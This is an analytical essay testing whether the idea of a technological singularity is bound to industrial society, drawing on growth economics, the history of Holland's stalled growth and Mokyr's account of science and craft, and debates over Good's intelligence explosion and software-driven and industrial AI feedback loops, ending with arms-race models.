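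In this model, runaway growth belongs to foragers and farmers, for whom more output meant more people, and industrial societies escaped it. If the old link between food and births had held, growth would have kept accelerating until something else stopped it. This complicates the historical objection to the singularity, which holds that self-feeding growth belongs to industrial society.

The early acceleration was too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. In the figures Jones used, the world's population grew from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Critics can also argue that a feedback loop in a model does not prove that one existed in history, and that the population figures are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before 1500.

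Once births stop responding to output, ideas can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers keeps rising for some other reason. With φ at 0.5, the growth rate of ideas, δ·L/√A, stays constant only if √A rises as fast as *L*. Ideas then grow about twice as fast as the number of researchers, so 1 per cent more researchers a year gives about 2 per cent more ideas. If the number of researchers levels off, the growth rate of ideas gradually falls towards zero.

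### Whether a take-off had to happen

The economic historian Joel Mokyr asks in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* whether economies a thousand years before the industrial revolution "already contained the seeds" of modern growth. If they did, every growing population was heading toward industrial society, and the conditions the critics call peculiar to it would have appeared eventually.

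In Jones's model, some industrial revolution was inevitable, because with his preferred parameter values the loop eventually produces a rapid rise in income even without any outside push. But the one that actually happened depended on the twentieth century's improvement in property rights, by which he means the share of output that goes to reward inventors. When he ran the simulation without that improvement, the take-off came more than 300 years later.

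Even the first half of this answer depends on the numbers. For people to get richer, new ideas must raise output per person faster than population growth lowers it by leaving less land for each person. With Jones's other values, this would never happen if φ were below about −1.25. Technology would keep improving and the population would keep growing for ever, but nobody would get richer. Jones chose a φ of 0.5 mainly because higher values implied that people around 5000 BC had spent an implausibly large amount on invention.

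Property rights are the largest factor in Jones's account. The yearly number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between the start of the simulation and the twentieth century. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, about 4 to the help of earlier ideas, and 245 to better rewards for inventors. But he did not observe those rewards. He set them, period by period, at whatever level made the simulated population match the historical estimates, so "property rights" covers everything the population loop does not explain. In the simulation, inventors receive nothing and the stock of ideas does not grow from 500 BC to AD 600 or from 1100 to 1500, even though those centuries include Chinese papermaking, Roman concrete, spectacles, mechanical clocks and the printing press.

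Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, makes the strongest claim that the take-off in growth was inevitable. His unified growth theory uses a single model to cover stagnation, take-off and modern growth. In the version he published with David Weil in 2000, a rising population gradually speeds up technical change until schooling becomes worthwhile. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on educating each one, and these educated children speed up technical change further. Jones counts an early draft of this model among those with something like an industrial revolution built in from the beginning.

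Galor's theory explains why births fell just as growth took off, and he has evidence for its early part. In 2011, he and Quamrul Ashraf showed that countries with better land or an earlier start in farming were more densely populated in 1500 but hardly any richer, as expected if extra output led to more people rather than higher incomes. Part of that evidence comes from McEvedy and Jones's population figures, which involve a lot of guesswork. The evidence also supports the theory's account of stagnation more than its account of escape. Economists have only one independent escape from stagnation to study, and they designed these models knowing that it had happened.

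### Growth that stopped in Holland

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) argued in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* that many societies began to grow quickly but did not keep doing so. If he is right, the loop did not make take-off inevitable. He called a spell in which population, living standards and technology all rise before growth fades an "efflorescence", or flowering. His cases include medieval Europe, Qing China and the Dutch Golden Age. Industrial growth after 1800 differed, in his view, because it combined engines burning fossil fuel, experimental science, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood both mechanics and experiment. He thought this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere but Britain.

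Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, is the best-documented case. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, used new national accounts that other historians had reconstructed:

| Period | What happened in Holland |
|---|---|
| 1540s to 1590s | Income per person rose about 56 per cent and population 37 per cent |
| 1590s to 1640s | Total output kept growing, but population caught up and income per person stalled |
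| 1640s to 1750s | Total output was never more than 2 per cent above its level in the 1640s |
| 1800 to 1807 | Income per person was 4.4 per cent above its level in the 1590s |

Growth of 56 per cent in fifty years is about 0.9 per cent a year, respectable even by nineteenth-century standards. Goldstone attributes this growth to a cluster of improvements in shipbuilding, fishing, farming, wind power, land drainage and the use of peat as fuel, and to the wars that ruined Antwerp, Holland's main trading rival. Services rose from 48 to 65 per cent of output in about twenty years, then stayed near that level for two centuries. The improvements had spread through the economy, and no comparable ones followed.

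Holland in the 1670s had more than two and a half times as many people as in the 1540s. It was also richer and better supplied with books and skilled workers. Under the simplest version of the loop, Holland should have been growing faster than ever.

Defenders of the loop can reply that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone who shares them. Dutch engineers were draining English fens in the 1630s, for example, and a pause in one small province is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. This is a fair defence of a loop operating across a continent, but those who make it can no longer claim that any particular society must keep accelerating once it has started.

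*Dating the Great Divergence*, a reply to Goldstone by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry (2020), objected that "efflorescence" covers two different patterns. In Italy, incomes rose after the Black Death and then fell back as the population recovered. China grew under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and again under the Ming, but neither gain lasted. But in Britain and Holland, incomes stayed on a plateau after each spurt, and the next spurt began from there. Broadberry thinks economies reached modern growth mainly by shrinking less often. He sees a similar pattern in Japan, which started from a lower level and later became the first Asian country to industrialise. That is some evidence against Goldstone's view that the combination was unlikely outside Britain, though by then the Japanese had British factories to copy.

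The two historians also disagree about when the British take-off began. Broadberry and his colleagues estimated that income per person grew 0.39 per cent a year in the second half of the eighteenth century. Goldstone doubts their figures for farm output, because other estimates of food production and the heights of army recruits suggest that people were eating less by 1800. If farm output per person fell by a quarter, as he thinks likely, the growth rate drops to 0.20 per cent. Broadberry rejects the correction but adds that it would hardly matter, since incomes were still rising while the population grew 0.77 per cent a year. He is right that this was new, but at 0.20 per cent a year an income takes about 350 years to double, so it is easy to see why Goldstone would not call it a take-off.

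Population growth alone does not explain why one of the flowerings Goldstone describes lasted, or why some countries in Broadberry's account stopped losing their gains.

### How science and craft came to help each other

Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work that offers an explanation. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), he divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge, such as a recipe or a drawing, describes how to do something. Propositional knowledge explains why it works. Before the industrial revolution, he argues, craftsmen had mostly prescriptive knowledge, philosophers had mostly propositional knowledge, and neither group learned much from the other. Heavy ploughs, windmills and printing presses had almost no visible effect on average income in England and Sweden between 1300 and 1700.

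A technique is hard to improve when no one knows why it works. In the 1840s the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he could not explain why, and many colleagues ignored him. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing air through molten iron would turn it into steel. Many ironmasters who bought licences got brittle metal because their ore contained phosphorus, which the process did not remove. About twenty years later, two men who knew chemistry found a furnace lining that removed it.

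From the seventeenth century, more people moved between workshop and laboratory. Experimenters weighed the air and made vacuums, and by 1712 Thomas Newcomen was selling an engine in which atmospheric pressure pushed down a piston. Mokyr adds two other conditions: Britain had many artisans who could build from others' designs, and its Parliament gave established interests fewer chances to block new machines.

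Mokyr's argument suggests that φ can change. Past ideas help new ones more when people know why the old ones worked, and when a potter can read what a chemist has written. While φ is low, growth would come as an efflorescence, in which a group of inventions spreads and growth then fades because nobody knows how to extend them. This is the best available answer to the puzzle of Holland, although Mokyr supports it with historical cases and nobody has measured φ for the eighteenth century.

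Some cases also count against his argument. James Hargreaves needed no scientific theory to invent the spinning jenny, one of the most important machines of the early industrial revolution, according to the economics website Econlib. Historians still argue about how much Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew about the vacuum experiments. Science probably mattered more for sustaining the industrial revolution than for starting it.

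This cooperation was under way before most people worked near an engine, which matters for the historical objection. If Mokyr is right, self-sustaining knowledge depends more on particular institutions and habits than on factories or coal. It would not have been inevitable, and a society without steam power might conceivably have developed it. But coal, science and open institutions came together only once, so historians cannot easily tell which of them was necessary.

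Growth since then has also been steadier than the phrase "self-generating" suggests. Income per person in Britain and Sweden has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year over the past two centuries, with no lasting acceleration. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the prize, offered an explanation in 1992. A company does research because a better product lets it earn a monopoly profit until a rival makes a better one. The more research all companies do, the sooner each loses its lead, and the less a lead is worth. This negative feedback limits how much research companies pay for, and growth in the model settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

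### Whether acceleration is a modern experience

In *Futures Past* (1979), the German historian Reinhart Koselleck traced when people began to feel that history was speeding up. He argued that for most of European history, people expected their children's lives to resemble their own, unless the world ended first. Between about 1750 and 1850, people's expectations diverged from their experience, and they began to think of the future as both different and approaching faster. Christians had long believed that God might shorten the time before the end of the world, but now politicians proposed to speed up history themselves. In 1793, Robespierre told the French Convention that it had a duty to hasten the revolution.

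Koselleck relied mainly on changes in the meaning of words, especially in German. Writers who had told separate histories of cities and kings began to speak of "history" as one process with a direction, much as later writers did with "technology". This is good evidence about educated people who wrote books, but not about the farm workers who made up most of the population. It also concerns what people felt, and they may have begun to feel acceleration only in modern times, long after it started. If Jones is right, population growth had been accelerating for thousands of years, too slowly for anyone to feel it.

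The experience does not seem to have depended on industry either. Robespierre spoke more than forty years before Germany's first railway and before British incomes had risen much. Europeans seem to have learned from the French Revolution, more than from the steam engine, that the world could change within a few years.

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (2005) and later work that modern societies have since come to need constant growth, innovation and acceleration to keep their institutions stable, which he calls dynamic stabilisation. Without growth, companies cut jobs, tax revenue no longer covers the pensions and health care that governments have promised, and voters lose confidence in those governments. Rosa supports this by analysing how such institutions work and by citing studies of how people use their time and how hurried they feel. His analysis of institutions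 is stronger evidence than the studies, because people can feel more hurried while working fewer hours than their grandparents did.

Holland's economy, by contrast, hardly grew for a century and a half after the 1640s, yet the Dutch Republic survived until a French army invaded in 1795. Greece fits Rosa's claim well. After 2008 its output fell by about a quarter, unemployment passed 27 per cent, and one of its two main governing parties nearly disappeared. But such a collapse would shake any society, so Japan is a better test of what happens when growth merely slows. Its economy has grown by about 1 per cent a year or less since the early 1990s, and its schools, courts and elections have carried on as usual. Rosa could reply that the Japanese government kept things stable by borrowing more than twice the country's annual output, and that the economy was still growing, if slowly. Modern institutions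 plausibly need some growth, but there is little evidence that they need growth to speed up.

### The rising cost of steady growth

If modern societies do need growth, sustaining it takes more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across the industries, products and companies it examined, the number of researchers had risen substantially while their individual productivity had fallen sharply. In its best-known example, sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund reached a similar result outside the United States.

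If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about a millionfold in forty years. Over roughly that period, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the growth rate of components stayed the same. To fit these figures, 1−φ in the idea equation must be about 0.21, since a million raised to the power 0.21 is about 18. That makes φ about 0.8. Past ideas helped chip designers a great deal, but not enough for a fixed number of them to keep up that growth. The steady pace of Moore's law, which singularity forecasters often cite as evidence of technology feeding on itself, depended on companies hiring ever more engineers.

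Later studies dispute the explanation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American companies over 45 years and found that the number of patents for a given amount of research has risen on average. Companies whose patenting grows faster still tend to raise their productivity faster, by about as much as before. The growth that patents do not account for has declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, concludes from such work that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a company can protect one invention with one patent or ten.

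*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses data on productivity in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 rather than patents. It reports that the return on research rose sharply but that new techniques also became obsolete faster, probably because rivals overtook them sooner. This pattern resembles Aghion and Howitt's model, with companies working harder to hold the same position. It would explain how each company's research could be more effective while the economy as a whole grew no faster.

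These studies differ on whether ideas, markets or rivals are the cause, but in all of them research spending has grown much faster than productivity. That cannot continue indefinitely with human researchers. Annual births worldwide have been falling since about 2012. Rich countries spend only around 3 per cent of their output on research, so they could keep moving people into research for a long time, but the share of people who do it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once that share stopped rising, on Jones's equation, the growth of ideas would slow along with population growth, unless machines could replace the researchers.

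## Whether machines that improve machines escape industrial limits

If growth depends on how many people do research, a machine that could do their work would restart the loop that falling birth rates broke, in which growth led to more researchers. Companies could then add researchers as fast as they could install computers. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case, because his machines would research how to build better machines.

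Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first account of the idea to 1959, six years before Good's 1965 paper. He also lists a 1951 remark by the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

### Good's premises

The argument takes up only a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step, it runs:

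1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth needs more support, part of which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if people designed the first such machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. But Good's argument also requires that each machine do what it is capable of and that the improvements not shrink from one generation to the next. Good called the explosion unquestionable and did not argue for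 either point.

No step in Good's argument refers to a factory, a market or a nation, which makes it the strongest reply to critics who say that the singularity has meaning only in industrial society. The argument even makes sense in ancient Athens. Suppose a school of philosophers had been able to train pupils who surpassed their teachers at everything, including teaching. Each generation would have surpassed the last by a wider margin, without any machinery. But one of the argument's premises was false in Athens. Socrates taught Plato and Plato taught Aristotle, and the progress more or less stopped there because every pupil had to start from infancy and no teacher could copy a good mind or alter its design.

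Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it. He argues that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, whereas almost every computer program can be improved.

Good did think about industry elsewhere. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to need an enormous number of parts working in parallel, and he tried to estimate what it would be worth. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, although he was unsure whether the value would be positive. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had written about costs, unemployment, and American and Russian machines joining forces. His logic leaves out industry, but he assumed that somebody would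 pay for the machine and build it.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Such a machine is better than people however the activities are weighted, so Good does not need a single scale of intelligence to compare them, but he does need one to compare that machine with its successor. If the second machine is better at mathematics than the first but worse at judging people, nobody can say that intelligence has grown without deciding how much each ability counts.

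In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that the habit of ranking minds on one scale became important in the late nineteenth century and helped to justify colonial rule and eugenics. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find Paris schoolchildren who needed extra help. American psychologists turned such tests into a measure of inherited worth, and during the First World War the US Army gave them to about 1.7 million recruits. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman, Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as feeble-minded.

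An industrial state with mass schooling and a conscript army had obvious uses for a single measure of intelligence. The measure can still be meaningful for other societies, just as a modern price index can describe Roman inflation. Cave's history is a stronger objection to another part of the singularity story, the assumption that a more intelligent machine would rule people. He argues that people who grew up with the idea that the most intelligent should rule will readily assume this. The conclusion needs a separate argument, and Good's four steps don't contain one.

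The case for treating intelligence as a single quantity is also statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Critics include Cosma Shalizi, who placed the singularity in the nineteenth century and, as Chalmers notes, regards *g* as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, it describes people, and a machine that does well at one mental task may not do well at others. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play draughts.

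Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that AI automates labour which people had already divided among themselves. He objects to the idea that intelligence exists inside a single mind. His history begins with the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group turned them into simple instructions, and dozens of workers, many of them former hairdressers, only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to replace the last group. Pasquinelli argues that today's programs still copy the organisation of collective work, now on the scale of everything people have written online.

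If he is right, a machine can take over a job only after people have arranged the job so that a machine can learn it. That would tie Good's loop to a society with an advanced division of labour. This fits language models fairly well, since they learned from human text, but it fits AlphaGo Zero less well. In 2017 this program, from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. People had still supplied the rules, which determined whether it had won. Much of AI research has similarly measurable results, such as whether a new program runs faster or makes fewer errors, but it is harder to score a decision about which problem is worth solving.

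Chalmers offered a way to keep Good's argument without assuming that intelligence exists as a single thing. He called it an "intelligence explosion without intelligence", and it needs only three assumptions:

- There is some ability, *G*, such that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with *G*.
- People can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
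- Some other ability that we care about, *H*, rises when *G* rises far enough.

*G* might be skill at programming, for example, and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. This change answers Cave's objection and largely answers Pasquinelli's, because programming skill is narrow enough to test and it does not matter who first organised the work. But it makes the link between *G* and *H* an open question. As Chalmers acknowledges, an explosion in programming ability might improve science without affecting anyone's ability to make peace.

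### Whether the gains shrink

The first of those assumptions contains what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the people who started the series. But if the gain halves every time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21 per cent, even if the series continues for ever.

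In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he questions why fast growth should then continue through several more powers of ten. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold before the end of the eighteenth month, and approaches infinity at that point. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown instead.

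Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) that companies spent on research. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so machines would face it too.

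His other main reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The parts of a modern chip are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so nobody can keep halving them for long.

Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought the gains might even grow. He cited Turing, whose design ability he considered only slightly greater than an average person's, but who produced the computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and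 designed no computers. I think most readers will find the Turing example weak, but Chalmers offered it only as a suggestive aside and left the question open.

The fishing argument is also weaker when machines do the research. Keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as many researchers, but it also multiplied the components on a chip about a millionfold. If the chips had done the research, the research workforce would have grown far more than eighteenfold, and progress would have sped up. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas stops the self-improvement loop only if it outpaces the growth of the machine workforce. Bottlenecks are the better objection, because chip researchers also needed laboratories and factories, which would not have multiplied by themselves.

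Thorstad's last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means an expected score of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Chalmers conceded that his own argument also depends on the scale, since a measure of intelligence that supports it will usually stop supporting it when replaced by its logarithm.

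Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that grows exponentially. In 2025 the research organisation METR published one. It tracks how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that AI systems complete successfully half the time, and that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This answers his challenge, but no test score can settle the dispute about machines improving machines, which depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

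### A loop in software alone

The test in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality when the number of chips stays the same. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or equally good ones at half the cost, and the process can repeat.

Researchers use *r* for the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If *S* is the quality of the software and *E* is the total effort, then S = E^r. If AI systems do all the research, *E* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *S* then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

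The table starts from a first doubling that takes a year.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 3 years |

Software improves a thousandfold in every row, but only the last two rows show an explosion. Using φ from the earlier equation for ideas, *r* equals 1/(1−φ), so chip design's φ of about 0.8 gives an *r* of about 5. The value of *r* for software is much less certain. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest a good chance that it is above 1, though it could be below.

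Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), built a fuller model at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Their model starts once AI has fully automated AI research. The outcome depends on how much this speeds up progress at first, on *r*, on how far software is from its limits, and on how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6. The model gave about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. These percentages combine their own guesses about each quantity, and the wide range for *r* means that nobody has measured it well.

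Even this loop has physical inputs. It needs manufactured chips, electricity to run them, and data. The stock of human writing is finite, although programs can produce their own data in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Above all, the loop needs experiments. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training idea works, and a thousand researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

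How much a shortage of computing power would limit self-improving machines depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on wages and computing costs at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily, but in another, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, they could hardly do so at all. The first result is compatible with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, while the second suggests that such an explosion would soon require more chips to continue.

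The recent history of AI gives some support to the second. In 2010 Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Companies have since found algorithms that work well, but mainly when run on enormous amounts of hardware.

### A loop that has to build factories

Once software progress has to wait for chips, the loop of machines improving machines depends on the physical economy, where steps take longer. A better chip design does not speed up construction steps such as the setting of concrete. TSMC announced a chip factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

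Robots could replace the workers in this loop, but someone has to build the robots first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and that it cannot rise much above the current trend until new factories open. Most parts are easy to obtain, with the main exception of the precision reducer, a gear unit that lets a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The supply of reducers limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond, so the shortage would only delay growth.

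Forethought calls rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. In its paper *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates the speed of this growth from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A steelworks buys coal, ore, machinery and labour, and the machinery makers buy steel. Binder uses the tables to calculate how quickly the whole system could make a copy of itself if labour cost nothing and owners put the output back into more production. He estimates that this would take about a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

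The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias. Doubling every year would be an enormous change, but a smaller one than the step from farming, when doubling took about a thousand years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss economies that double every week. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, followed by machines that reproduce themselves and then manufacturing that places individual atoms. They also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This claim is surprising, but it is compatible with a slower start, since each round of improvement can take years and still be shorter than the last.

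The estimates describe what an economy could do if free labour existed and its owners wanted as much growth as possible. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, the episode in which Binder set out his figures, fairly noted that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Input-output tables also describe today's mix of industries, but an economy that doubled every year would soon need things that no present industry makes.

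The historical objection applies differently to the two loops. A society without powered machinery could not start either, since both need chips. But a software explosion would use factories that already exist, and might for a time outpace the economy that built them. An industrial explosion would be industrial society continuing without its workers. It would still need mines, power stations and owners who reinvest, so it fits almost exactly the critics' description of the singularity as an idea bound to industry.

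### Where the loop stood in September 2026

The best-known current figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. The index estimates how much of the company's own AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

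Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model that same month, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so the steep rise may not mean that research was already going much faster. This finding is also self-reported.

The two findings are compatible under Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, because Claude can lead a large share of the tasks while research speeds up only modestly. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) times as fast, or about 35 per cent faster. Claude would have to lead at least half of the work to double the pace this way. The calculation is rough because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of what it does is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

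The same caution applies to counts of computer code, because writing code is only one step in research. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to sceptics, Claude wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Engineers still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

AI systems now do a measurable part of the work of improving AI, but Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged this feedback "not currently strong enough" for runaway growth. The available figures do not show growth that fast, and they cover too short a period to establish a trend. The two values of Anthropic's index are only six months apart, and the software model by Davidson and Houlden begins only when AI does all the research.

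### Whether electricity is the right comparison

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that industrial history is a good guide to what happens next. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and getting people to change their habits, which is slower still. They note that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

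Electricity is an example of such a delay. Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical drive from electric motors until around 1920. Early buyers often replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. Owners gained much more when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this account of slow adoption but denies that it settles the matter. It argues that the delay reflects how institutions work, and that a change can come slowly and still be unlike any earlier one. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI can do some of the thinking. The reply also objects to comparing AI with the personal computer, since people took up search engines, smartphones and social media in years rather than decades.

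Critics of the singularity usually accuse its believers of treating industrial history as if it were all of history, but in this dispute the sceptics generalise from the industrial age and their opponents say that it may be the wrong guide. The two sides could both be right about different things. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would delay an industrial explosion and most effects on ordinary life. It would delay a loop in software much less, because that needs only a few AI companies to adopt their own products, and their engineers do so at once.

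Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the usual idea of "superintelligence" makes sense. They hold that species cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Humans gain power by using tools, including AI, so the proper comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. According to the reply, this makes their claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it.

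Chess offers a test of the claim. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for some years such teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the importance of speed in chess. They argue that in many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people already perform close to that limit.

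They applied this argument to forecasting and persuasion, but later evidence on persuasion has gone against them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study is a preprint and covers only one skill, but it suggests that the best human performance on a task is a poor guide to the best possible performance. Good's argument requires this to be true of designing machines.

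## How arms races work and whether they need industry

The fourth assumption behind the singularity is that rivalry will make owners keep paying for machines that design better machines, as Vinge expected. This describes an arms race, a build-up in which each of two or more rivals adds to its weapons because the others do. The critics are right about this assumption if only industrial states have arms races. If arms races are as old as war, the critics can argue instead that thousands of years of them produced no singularity.

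### Why defence looks like a threat

In 479 BC, after the Greeks had driven out a Persian army, the Athenians began to rebuild their city walls. According to the historian Thucydides, the Spartans asked them to stop. The walls were defensive, but Sparta's strength was its infantry and Athens had the largest fleet in Greece. With walls, the Athenians could send their ships anywhere without worrying that a Spartan army would attack the city. They kept the Spartans talking until the walls were high enough to defend.

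The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they protect themselves, and the steps one state takes for its own safety usually make its neighbours less safe. Even if nobody wants a war, the neighbours may then arm too, and the first state will have spent more without becoming any safer.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is severe when attack is easier than defence and a neighbour cannot tell which of the two a weapon is for. It is mild when defence is easier and everyone can recognise a defensive weapon. The dilemma needs only separate powers that can hurt one another and cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so it can arise without industry.

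### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, put this reasoning into mathematics. Let *x* be the arms of one side and *y* the arms of the other:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = k·x − a·y + g

Here *k* is how strongly each side reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constant *g* represents standing grievance, which would lead a country to arm even against a rival with no weapons.

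Suppose that *a* is 0.3, *g* is 1 and the two sides start level. Then *x* and *y* are always equal, and both equations become

dx/dt = (k − a)·x + g

If *k* is 0.2, this is 1 − 0.1x. Arms rise when *x* is below 10 and fall when above, so both sides settle at 10. If *k* is 0.4, it is 0.1x + 1, which is always positive, so arms grow without limit. Dividing by *x* gives a growth rate of 10 per cent plus 1/x, which tends to 10 per cent a year as *x* grows. The table shows each side's arms if both start at 5.

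| Year | Arms if *k* = 0.2 | Arms if *k* = 0.4 | Yearly growth rate if *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 30.8 | 13.2% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 100.8 | 11.0% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 2,216 | 10.0% |

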